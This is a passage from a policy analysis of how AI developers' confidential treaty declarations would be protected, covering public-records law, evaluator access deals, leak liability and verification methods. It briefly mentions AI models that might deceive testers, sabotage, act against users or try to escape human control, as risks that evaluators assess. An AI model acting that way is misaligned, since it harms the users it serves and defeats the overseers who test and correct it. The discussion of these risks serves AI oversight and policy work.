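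Without such a law, a British AI declaration would depend for protection mainly on section 43, which covers trade secrets and information whose release would harm commercial interests. Officials can use it only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If a developer could sue the government for breach of confidence over the release, an absolute exemption for confidential information might apply instead.

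In Britain, separate regulations from 2004 cover environmental information and override other laws that prohibit disclosure. Officials can't use commercial secrecy to withhold information about emissions. A data centre's electricity use could count as environmental information, and a rival that knew it could estimate the number of chips inside. A statute that protected chip counts might therefore not fully protect them.

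Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, residents and registered companies access to documents held by EU institutions, so an American or Chinese competitor can file a request through a European subsidiary. An institution must refuse if release would harm commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would harm public security, defence or international relations, and no public interest can override that refusal. An institution that held treaty declarations would therefore probably prefer to rely on the international relations exception.

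European courts can be less protective of companies than American ones. In *PTC Therapeutics v. EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice let the European Medicines Agency release most of a clinical trial report on a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The company wanted to keep the whole report secret, but the court held that the company had to explain specifically how releasing particular passages would harm it. A developer that asked the EU to treat its entire declaration as secret might get the same answer.

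### Public-records rules for AI developers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, exempts some AI safety reports from the California Public Records Act. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of models. Both are exempt, as are certain reports from employees. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the developers. The law does not require developers to tell the state how much compute they used, so the exemption protects safety reports more than production secrets.

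The exemption applies only to state records. SB 53 lets California pass the reports to the federal government, and a federal agency that received a copy would have to apply FOIA. Since a state government counts as a "person", Exemption 4 could still cover the report, but only if the agency showed that its contents were commercial and confidential. An account of a model trying to deceive its testers could damage the developer's reputation without describing any sale or profit, and the D.C. Circuit has held that reputational harm alone does not make information commercial.

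Lawmakers agreed to amend New York's RAISE Act to follow California's law more closely. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Under the state's general Freedom of Information Law, an agency can withhold trade secrets and company information whose release would cause "substantial injury" to the company's competitive position. This test resembles the one the Supreme Court abandoned for federal records, and any AI report without a specific exemption would have to meet it to be withheld.

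The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission, so anyone entitled to use Regulation 1049/2001 can request its documents. The AI Act's duty of secrecy would help the Commission argue for refusal. EU courts have also let the Commission presume that releasing certain documents, such as merger files, would do harm. The Commission could ask for the same presumption for files on AI models, but a requester could still argue that the public interest in disclosure outweighs the harm.

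A developer's best protection in the EU may be that the AI Office often has nothing to release. Developers keep their completed documentation forms and send the office the items it asks for. A treaty could copy this arrangement for the most valuable fields in a declaration.

### The case for letting the public see

Secrecy also protects companies with something embarrassing to hide and governments that enforce the law badly. Varadarajan's *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* gives examples of information the public has reason to want, including Boeing's documents on the 737 Max after two fatal crashes and reports of injuries at Amazon warehouses. In the *Argus Leader* case, the newspaper was investigating fraud in the food-stamp programme. Seife wanted to know why officials had approved a drug that their own experts thought unproven.

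The public would have similar reasons to want AI declarations. If a government approved a dangerous training run or ignored a false declaration, journalists might be the first outside government to find out. Researchers could use declared figures to track how quickly training compute grows, instead of estimating it from company announcements. Citizens of a country that had accepted limits could check whether its companies were complying, and foreign governments might trust its declarations more as a result.

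Releasing a declaration to one requester in effect releases it to everyone, including governments that have refused to join the treaty. A developer that expects competitors to read its declaration will give the shortest and vaguest answers the law allows, which makes the treaty body's work harder. Requests also often have little to do with public oversight. Varadarajan cites work by the legal scholar Margaret Kwoka, who found that profit-seeking requesters had crowded out the journalists for whom Congress largely designed the US Freedom of Information Act.

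The arguments for secrecy are strongest for code, data recipes and checkpoints. Outsiders can judge whether a government is enforcing the treaty without seeing them. The arguments are much weaker for the developer's name, the date of a completed run and the government's decision on it. An exemption like the one for the Additional Protocol would hide all of this information. A list of protected fields, like the one in part 718, would let officials release the name, date and decision.

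Training compute is between these extremes, and a time limit on secrecy would suit it. A government could keep the exact figure secret for two or three years and then publish it. By then the figure would be of little use to a competitor, but a researcher could still compare it with what the developer and the government had claimed at the time. The same rule would not suit checkpoints, which stay dangerous for much longer.

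## What protections do AI developers ask for when they give information to governments?

No AI developer has negotiated a treaty that would make its government declare training runs, so what developers would demand from one can only be inferred from how they have acted in similar situations. Developers commented on European reporting rules while experts were drafting them, xAI sued California over a disclosure law, and in autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies on written terms. A rival country's government was not meant to read the data in any of these cases, so developers would probably want a treaty body to give their data at least as much protection.

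### What developers wanted from the European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their models, and one way to comply is to follow the voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code between September 2024 and July 2025, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Developers also had their own workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that this gave the largest companies privileged access.

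In public, the companies objected more to copyright rules and mandatory outside testing than to reporting to officials. Google came closest to demanding secrecy. When its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, announced in July 2025 that the company would sign, he warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe.

The code's protection of trade secrets grew stronger during drafting. Under early drafts, developers were expected to publish their safety frameworks and reports, minus sensitive passages. Under the final code, they publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce serious risks. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of each request for documentation, and may ask only for what is strictly necessary. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the companies, because the AI Act protected trade secrets before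 drafting began.

The Commission also wrote a template for the public summary of training data that the Act requires. As on the form for Schedule 3 chemicals, developers report the amount of text as one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens and a rival's 50 trillion would both fall in the top range. Developers must list the internet domains from which they took the most material, but they do not have to name the publishers that licensed data to them.

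Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright rules overreach. Neither company gave trade secrets as its main reason, and the Act still requires both to document their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code, but no Chinese developer was on the list of signatories in August 2025. This may suggest that most large Western developers will accept reports to a regulator if the forms are short and little becomes public.

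### What the AI Office may do with the data

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data they strictly need to assess risks and use their powers. They must have adequate cybersecurity and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

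Deleting a declaration protects a company better than any secrecy class, because nobody can steal a deleted file. But a treaty body might need old declarations. If a whistleblower revealed a hidden training run from three years earlier, inspectors would want to know what the developer had declared at the time.

The secrecy duty in Article 78 of the EU AI Act has exceptions. Authorities can still exchange information and issue warnings, and companies must still provide evidence under criminal law. The duty also doesn't override the EU's trade secrets directive, which protects people who reveal misconduct in the public interest. The Commission and member states can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate secrecy, and Article 78 doesn't let the developer veto this.

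The AI Office can also obtain much more than the documentation form contains. If the documents are not enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model itself through its customer interface or other technical means, including its source code. Article 78 would then have to protect some of a developer's most valuable secrets. It has no separate clause forbidding officials to use those secrets in another investigation. The deletion rule only implies that limit, so a developer would probably want a treaty to state it explicitly.

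### xAI's lawsuit against California

California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data on their websites, where competitors can also read it. The summary covers the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, how the data were cleaned, when they were collected, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. Developers can give the number of data points as a range.

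xAI sued in late December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets, their size and its cleaning methods were trade secrets, and that forced publication would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violated its freedom of speech and was too vague about how much detail to give. California answered that the law asks only for a high-level summary, which a developer can write without revealing trade secrets, and that xAI had not identified any particular secret at risk.

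In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that details of datasets could be trade secrets, but found xAI's description of its datasets too general. The company had not shown, for example, that its datasets or its methods of cleaning them were unusual. The ruling was preliminary, so it did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

The case shows how hard it is to prove that a secret exists without describing it. A court can accept a description under seal, but a company may not want to write one at all. Developers would therefore have good reason to ask that a treaty name the protected fields in advance, as the US rules for chemical declarations do.

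Without such a law, developers say little about their data. OpenAI says it trained o3 and o4-mini on public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and human trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of 0 for disclosure of how it acquires data.

Besides competitors, developers worry about copyright owners, who could use a detailed list of training data sources to sue them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated books. In 2024 OpenAI and authors who were suing it agreed that the authors' representatives could inspect its training data in a secure room, on a computer without internet access, and without recording devices. A developer that accepted these terms in a lawsuit would find it hard to argue that similar terms for treaty inspectors are unworkable.

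### The terms for outside evaluators

Evaluators who test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour do similar work to inspectors. The main difference is that developers invite them. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give such evaluators the kind of access employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same.

Anthropic began by hosting six METR employees (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), who received company equipment and workspace (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. It therefore lets evaluators read the information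 and publish their conclusions. The evaluators must not own shares in Anthropic. The company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

Earlier terms were stricter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have blocked their review for METR or removed any part of it, though the company removed nothing.

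Anthropic removed much more from a report that METR published two weeks later on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had seen figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could redact anything non-public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that redactions had occurred and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

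In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols that include a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, and periods for responsible disclosure before publication. Depending on the task, assessors can see checkpoints, source code and training data. The EU form leaves out these fields, which suggests that developers care more about where outsiders read their secrets and what information leaves the premises than about whether outsiders read them at all.

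Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each person after checking for security risks and conflicts of interest, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish results about the internal models, but it gives its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and can take disputes to that committee.

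Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two of the pilot's conditions. OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The second condition gives OpenAI some control over a whistleblower's evidence, although Apollo can say that the company refused to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's promise.

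OpenAI's limits on access may already be affecting Apollo's safety work. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo might be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models could act against users.

### What Amodei would make compulsory

These arrangements are mostly voluntary, so a developer can end them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a wider power to pace development. Under this proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one.

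Each element would give outsiders more information. Regulators would read risk assessments, auditors would test models, and evaluators would watch training as it happened. To enforce the waiting period, someone would have to know when a developer had finished a model and what it was using the model for. That information is close to the checkpoint and schedule data that rivals would find most valuable.

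Amodei also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. At least one frontier developer supports compulsory inspection, but that doesn't mean it would admit inspectors from China. Domestic law is also uncertain. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans and could advance after Democrats take control of Congress in January, though the White House may resist.

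### The likely demands and what they would cost

All the demands in this list are inferences.

| Likely demand | What suggests it |
|---|---|
| Fewer fields | Google's warning about trade secrets and xAI's lawsuit |
| Weights stay inside the company | Evaluators work on company premises and equipment |
| A security standard for recipients | The cybersecurity duty in Article 78 |
| Vetting of inspectors and limits on their later jobs | OpenAI approves evaluators and has cooling-off periods |
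| No use for other purposes | The deletion rule in Article 78 and the threat of copyright suits |
| Equal duties for foreign rivals | Calls for coordination with China |
| Review before publication | Redaction rights at both Anthropic and OpenAI |

**Fewer fields** would do little harm if the omitted ones have nothing to do with the treaty's limits. A treaty on training compute doesn't need the names of data suppliers. But a shorter form also removes a check, because the formula that lets a rival calculate a missing figure also lets an inspector test the declared ones. Suppose a developer declares 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters and 100 trillion tokens. The last two figures imply 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, twice the declared total, so something is wrong. An inspector who sees only the total can't detect this. The developer could preserve the check without putting the other two figures in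 a file abroad by keeping them on its premises for inspectors to read.

Developers can also keep the weights inside the company without weakening inspections much, provided inspectors can run their own tests there. An inspector who uses the developer's computer has to trust that it is running the declared model and not a weaker substitute, so the treaty body would need a way to confirm this, comparable to the IAEA's seals. If developers refused even supervised access to the weights, inspectors could not check claims about what a model can do.

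A **security standard for recipients** would help both developers and governments. METR already holds several developers' secrets, and its experience shows what a small organisation has to do to protect them. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda", lets only the researchers on a project see a model's output, and arranges security tests and audits at least once a year. It also warns staff that confirming they don't have access to a model can reveal confidential information.

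METR (2026) reports two attacks despite its precautions. In March someone stole a key to public models and used up a lot of paid credit. In May attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes it lost nothing sensitive, but treated both incidents as near misses. Many National Authorities would find METR's precautions hard to match, so a strict security standard could keep poorer states from receiving declarations. A government that wanted to delay could also always find another weakness in the treaty body's security.

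**Vetting inspectors** is a reasonable request, and states can already refuse individual IAEA inspectors. It becomes a problem if every developer has a veto, because few people understand frontier training. If three developers each rejected 30 percent of candidates for unrelated reasons, only 34 percent (0.7³) would be acceptable to all three. Developers should have to give a specific reason, such as a recent job with a competitor, and someone else should decide whether it is good enough.

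Limits on inspectors' **later jobs** would reduce the risk that they carry one developer's methods to another. A ban of one or two years would give most of the protection, since most training methods lose their value within about a year. A longer ban would put off the engineers the treaty body most needs, unless the body paid them during the ban. Any such ban would be more than developers can get from their own staff in California, where the law voids most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor.

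A ban on **use for other purposes** hardly affects verification. It might make developers more honest, since they could describe their training data without helping copyright owners to sue. But it can harm other public interests. If a declaration revealed that a model was about to cause serious harm, an absolute ban would stop officials from warning the people who could prevent it. An exception for imminent danger would solve most of this problem, but developers would want it much narrower than the US chemical law's exception for enforcing "any other law".

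**Equal duties for foreign rivals** would improve verification, because more of the world's training would be open to inspection. The chemical industry made a similar offer in 1991. Declarations would never begin, though, if each country's developers refused to report anything until their competitors did. Governments could agree on a common starting date, or begin with a few fields and add more as other states joined.

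**Review before publication** is the protection that could do the most harm. It is harmless if a developer can only check a public summary for trade secrets. But if the developer could remove evidence from the findings that the treaty body sends to governments, it could hide a violation. An AI treaty would need a rule like the OPCW's, which lets inspectors report a relevant fact even if a state objects.

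### Can a trade secret hide a safety problem?

Critics of the evaluator agreements say secrecy protects more than commercial interests. The dispute over METR's November report is the clearest example, because the report was about whether AI had begun to accelerate its own development.

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same document, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of its indicators implied 1.97. Anthropic also thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement wasn't false, but it gave little idea of how close the figure was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk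 Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

A committee of the British Parliament then asked Anthropic for the complete METR report. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December because the missing information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason not to publish the information did not justify refusing the committee a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He said the refusal reinforced concerns that developers were putting competition before public safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential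 RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions as necessary to get the report, but supported a call for Congress to subpoena the full evidence.

Anthropic's argument has some merit. If faster methods spread, the race Anthropic wants to slow would be harder to control, and a parliamentary committee may be easier to break into than an AI company. But what counts as commercially sensitive can change quickly. On the day of White's letter, Anthropic published its pretraining losses, as OpenAI had already done.

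Others doubt that friendly evaluators can test such claims. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, has social ties to people at AI companies, and depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. The companies involved approved which non-public information METR could disclose in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR admits that its wish for good relations affected which redactions it contested. A treaty body with a legal right of access would depend less on goodwill, though states could still obstruct it.

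Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to checking claims about safety than claims about compute. An inspector can count chips and compare the result with a declared total. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so evaluators rely largely on judgement. If other experts can't see the evidence, they can't tell whether the judgement was good or develop better methods. A treaty under which inspectors certify models as safe would therefore have to require more disclosure than one that only limits training compute.

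A reviewer who has read the full text can check whether a redaction is justified. METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions, and the reasons for them, in an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, but it could not reverse a redaction it criticised. California's SB 53, which Anthropic supported, lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish, but they must describe and justify what they remove and keep the original for five years. A treaty could let an independent official restore a passage unless the developer showed how a competitor would benefit from reading it. The official could also set an expiry date for each redaction.

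## Who pays if a declared secret gets out?

A company whose secret leaks from the OPCW will usually bear the loss itself unless its own government agrees to pay. The United States has agreed to pay in some cases, under its 1998 law implementing the Convention.

### Why a claim abroad is likely to fail

Paragraph 22 of the Confidentiality Annex frees the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, even if an internal investigation identifies who was responsible. If the Director-General waived the employee's immunity, the company whose secret leaked could sue that person, but few inspectors could compensate it for the loss of a secret chemical process. The company can't take its case to the Confidentiality Commission either.

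Other international agreements don't help much. Tanzman and Kellman found that the main intellectual property treaties had no procedure for disputes arising from the Convention and did not protect confidential business information. The World Trade Organization's rules do protect trade secrets, but only a government can bring a case under them.

A company can also sue the competitor that used its secret. If it sues in the competitor's own country, it needs a court that is willing to enforce trade secret law and evidence of how the competitor got the information.

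### What an American company can claim

On 23 April 1997, the day before the Senate approved the Convention, Moore (1997) warned in *Six Faulty Reasons for Supporting the Chemical Weapons Convention* that inspectors could seize trade secrets "without compensation". Congress addressed this objection the next year in 22 U.S.C. § 6713.

If an OPCW inspector sells an American company's catalyst recipe to a foreign manufacturer, the company can sue the US government in two ways, and the government can't claim sovereign immunity in either.

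| | Claim for a taking of property | Tort claim |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | An act by an OPCW or US employee took property without just compensation | An OPCW or US employee acting under the Convention committed a civil wrong |
| Court | Court of Federal Claims, or a district court for up to $10,000 | District court |
| Notice | One year | None required by this section |
| Proof | The company makes an initial case, then the government must disprove it | No special rule |

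During the one-year notice period, the State Department must pursue whatever diplomatic and other remedies it considers appropriate. The company can avoid this delay by suing in tort, but it then loses the easier rule on proof.

To claim a taking, the company must show that an OPCW official or inspector divulged or took its information without authorisation. The court considers the information's value, significance and availability, how far it rests on patents or trade secrets, and whether the technology emerged elsewhere a reasonable time after the inspection. If the company's evidence is good enough, the government must disprove the claim. This falls between the two standards of proof that the Office of Technology Assessment had warned against, but it favours a company that has made its initial case, because the government would struggle to prove that an inspector disclosed nothing.

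The law has an important gap for leaks by other governments. If another country's foreign ministry lawfully received a declaration from the OPCW and passed it to a local manufacturer, no OPCW or US employee would have done anything wrong, so the American company would probably have no claim against its own government. The rule on proof also mentions only OPCW staff, so it is unclear how it would apply to a leak from the Commerce Department.

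The company can also sue the foreign manufacturer in a US court for acquiring, receiving or using the recipe. This is worthwhile mainly if the manufacturer has assets or customers in the United States.

### How the government gets its money back

The U.S. Code makes it policy to recover everything the government pays because of an OPCW employee. The Attorney General can sue a foreign state that refuses to reimburse the United States if the inspector was its national and acted at its direction. The Attorney General could not bring this suit against a state that recruited an inspector of another nationality.

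A state or company that knowingly helps leak a declared secret could face American sanctions. If the president finds persuasive information that a state knowingly helped or encouraged a leak, then for at least five years the state loses American arms sales, most aid, access to some technology and bank loans, and landing rights for its state-owned airlines. A company that knowingly helped an inspector leak a secret faces similar restrictions for at least ten years, and the president can freeze its assets. The government can suspend the sanctions if the state or company pays full compensation, and the president can waive sanctions on a state for national security reasons.

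Visa bans also apply to people who leak or trade in American companies' secrets, and to their spouses and minor children. These measures could deter a small country or a manufacturer that sells to Americans, but they would matter less to a rival power that buys no American arms and receives no aid.

### When disclosure takes property

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. The leading case on trade secrets is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data to get its pesticides registered. It challenged a law that let the Environmental Protection Agency publish much of this data and use it to assess other companies' products.

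The Court held that a trade secret is property if state law recognises it as such and the owner has protected it. The owner loses that property once others can see or use the information. The Court considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still have used its data to develop new products, because the value of a trade secret lies in keeping competitors out.

Whether Monsanto could claim compensation depended on what the law had promised when it submitted the data.

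| Date of submission | Law at the time | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Silent on disclosing these data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Promised secrecy for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After 30 September 1978 | Allowed disclosure | No |

The Court reasoned that without an explicit promise, a company in a heavily regulated industry had to expect that the government might publish its data. The criminal penalties in the Trade Secrets Act were not such a promise. After 1978, Monsanto knew the conditions and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell pesticides. Even for data from the middle period, it could only seek compensation, not stop the agency from disclosing the data.

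The Ninth Circuit took this reasoning further in *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon makes drug companies report their costs and the reasons for price rises, and can publish trade secrets from these reports if the public interest requires it. The court rejected the industry's argument that every such publication would be an unconstitutional taking. It thought drug companies should expect disclosure rules because their industry has long been regulated, and that a secret made up of many pieces of data might keep much of its value if the state published only some of them.

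Oregon had not yet published any of the thousands of claimed secrets, so the court did not have to decide whether a particular release would require compensation. The industry has asked the Supreme Court to review the case. One question is whether companies in highly regulated industries can ever reasonably expect the government to protect their trade secrets (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O’Day*, 2026). In June the Court asked the federal government for its opinion (Scherer, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*, 2026).

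### A declared training method

If a developer had to declare exactly how it filters its training data and that declaration leaked, it would first have to show that the method is a trade secret. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) distinguishes between a specific new filtering rule, which could qualify, and the general fact that a developer filters its data, which probably would not. xAI's lawsuit over California's training-data law raises the same question. The case was before the Ninth Circuit in July 2026, when the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supported greater transparency.

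The developer's claim would then depend on the law in force when it declared the method. If Congress had promised secrecy and the government later published the method, the developer would be in the same position as Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978. But if the law openly provided for sharing declarations with other States Parties, the developer would have little basis for claiming compensation if a State Party such as China received its declaration. Developers should therefore check the list of permitted recipients carefully, because a general promise of confidentiality would not override it.

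AI developers have one argument that Monsanto lacked. The Court pointed out that a pesticide company could keep its data secret by selling only abroad. If a treaty covered every country with enough chips for frontier training, a developer could not avoid declaring its method by moving. A court might then be less willing to treat the declaration as a voluntary exchange. The US law that implements the chemical treaty forbids the government to require anyone to give up constitutional rights to get a federal contract or benefit. A similar clause in an AI law might strengthen the developer's case.

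Hattingh thinks developers had little reason to expect permanent secrecy for general summaries of their data, because AI regulation was only beginning when they developed their methods. But the Ninth Circuit's point about long regulation is weaker for AI than for drugs. That point will grow stronger as more disclosure laws pass, so developers that want a promise of secrecy have reason to seek it early.

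The constitutional argument is weaker for theft, because courts generally treat a taking as something the government has authorised, and an official who sells a secret acts without authorisation. For chemical companies, section 6713 helps by treating acts under the Convention as acts for a public purpose. AI developers would need a similar provision, preferably one that also covered hacking and leaks by foreign governments.

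The pesticide law also sets out how competitors pay for authorised use of a company's data. A company that registers a new active ingredient gets ten years in which the agency can't use its data for a competitor without permission. After that, until the fifteenth year, a competitor can rely on the data if it offers to pay. If they can't agree on a price, either company can ask for binding arbitration. An AI treaty might need something similar if it let developers use only approved training techniques, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes. Ten years of exclusive use would be far too long in AI, but the developer that got a technique approved could have a few months, after which its competitors would pay to use it.

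### How would a developer prove a leak?

If the first sign of a leak is a rival's similar product, the secret's owner has to rule out independent discovery, which is more likely in AI than in chemistry.

Imagine a chemical company that puts the chance of a leak through the treaty body at 5 percent, and the chance that a rival will independently discover its process within two years at 2 percent. If a leak makes it certain that the rival will use the process, and the rival does start using it, the chance that there was a leak is:

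0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 72 percent

For an AI method, the chance of independent discovery in the same period might be 50 percent, which would lower the result to about 10 percent. That is well below the "more likely than not" standard that US civil courts normally use. These probabilities are invented, but they show why the same suspicious timing would be much weaker evidence in an AI case. A rival can also use a stolen training method without leaving an obvious trace in the finished model.

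A developer could improve its chances by putting a different harmless detail, such as the order of comments in the code, into each recipient's copy. This would help identify the source of a stolen file, though not of a method that someone had memorised. It would also help if developers heard about leaks quickly. When the U.S. Senate approved the chemical treaty, it required the president to report within 15 days any known leak of American intelligence held by the OPCW. An AI treaty could entitle developers to be told of a suspected leak within the same period.

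### How much is the secret worth?

The size of a claim depends on how the court measures the loss. A method might have cost $20 million to develop, save a rival $500 million on its next training run, and give its owner a six-month lead worth $100 million a month. In the *Monsanto* case, the Supreme Court referred to the loss in the data's market value, which for this method could be several hundred million dollars. A treaty body with a budget like the OPCW's, about €80 million a year, could not pay such a claim without a large contribution from its members.

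The loss also depends on when the method leaks. If it leaked five months into the lead, the owner would lose about $100 million, not $600 million. The court would have to decide when the rival got the method and when the rival would otherwise have found it. Requiring a year's notice before a claim, as section 6713 does, would be especially awkward in AI because the method might be common knowledge by the time the case began.

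### Which remedy would work best?

| Option | Who pays | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| State liability | Taxpayers | Small states may be unable to pay |
| Compensation fund | Developers or States Parties | One break-in could exhaust it |
| Insurance | Insurers, from premiums | Little claims history on which to base prices |
| Criminal penalties | Nobody compensates the developer | Immunity, and culprits who can't be found |
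| Sanctions | The state or company that benefited, if it agrees to settle | Needs evidence of who was responsible |

**State liability**, under which the developer's own government pays, is the most practical starting point because the developer can sue at home instead of trying to collect from a foreign government. It also gives officials a reason to send fewer secrets abroad. The government is better placed than the developer to recover the money from a state that caused the leak, but it may prefer not to start a diplomatic quarrel. An AI law should therefore require it to pay the developer whether or not it recovers anything.

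A **compensation fund** could cover leaks whose source nobody can identify. Since developers would be tempted to exaggerate their losses, each could state the value of a method in advance and pay a percentage of it into the fund. At 2 percent, a developer would pay $8 million to insure a method for $400 million. The insured value could then halve every six months, so the developer would receive $100 million if the method leaked after a year. The fund would have to keep these values secret, because thieves could use them to choose which files to steal. It would also need an upper limit on payments, since a break-in at the treaty body could expose every developer's secrets at once.

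**Insurance** has the same problem with simultaneous losses. Insurers would also have little evidence for setting prices, because thefts of trade secrets from treaty bodies may go unnoticed. They might still offer limited cover, and their demands for better security could be useful.

**Criminal penalties** may deter careless or dishonest officials in national offices. Tanzman and Kellman found that breaking the secrecy rules carried a maximum prison term of two years in Britain and ten in South Africa. But a prosecution doesn't compensate the company, and OPCW staff normally have immunity.

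Sanctions are better suited to deliberate theft by a state, if the evidence is good enough. But they could damage the treaty if the accused state responded by refusing inspections. Demanding payment first, and imposing sanctions only if the state refused to pay, would give it a way to settle.

Compensation works least well for stolen checkpoints. A payment might cover the developer's lost sales, but it would not stop someone from using the model in an attack. Full compensation could also make a developer less careful with checkpoints stored on its own premises. The fund should therefore pay only part of the loss, and only if the developer had met the treaty's security standard.

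## Can a declaration be checked without being read?

A treaty body can check some parts of a declaration without seeing the secrets behind them, but the methods that hide the most are the least ready. In the most far-reaching scheme, proposed by Baker and colleagues, developers would declare their weights, training data and code in full, but only to secure machines that reveal little more than whether the developer has complied. Other methods only reduce how much inspectors read.

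| Method | What the treaty body learns | What stays secret | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | The range that contains a figure | The exact figure | Usable now |
| Records kept on site | Whatever inspectors read there | The files, from anyone who doesn't visit | Usable now |
| Cryptographic commitments | That a record hasn't changed since the developer filed its code | Every record that stays closed | Usable now for files; only a design for a data centre's whole traffic |
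| Re-running samples | Whether sampled training steps give the declared result | Code, data and weights, if the cluster is sealed | Algorithms are advanced, secure clusters are not |
| Attestation by chips | Which software and model a chip ran | Weights and data | On the market, but probably not safe against a hostile state |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That one statement about hidden data is true | Everything else about the data | Possible for testing small models, far too slow for training |

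### Reporting in bands

Suppose a declaration gives training compute only as a band between 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (10 to the power of 25.5) and 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival that knows the model has 2 × 10¹¹ active parameters can estimate how much data the developer used by dividing the compute by six times the parameter count. The band gives a range of about 26 to 83 trillion tokens, while the exact figure of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have given 50 trillion. The chemical treaty's production ranges for Schedule 3 plants hide a factory's output in the same way.

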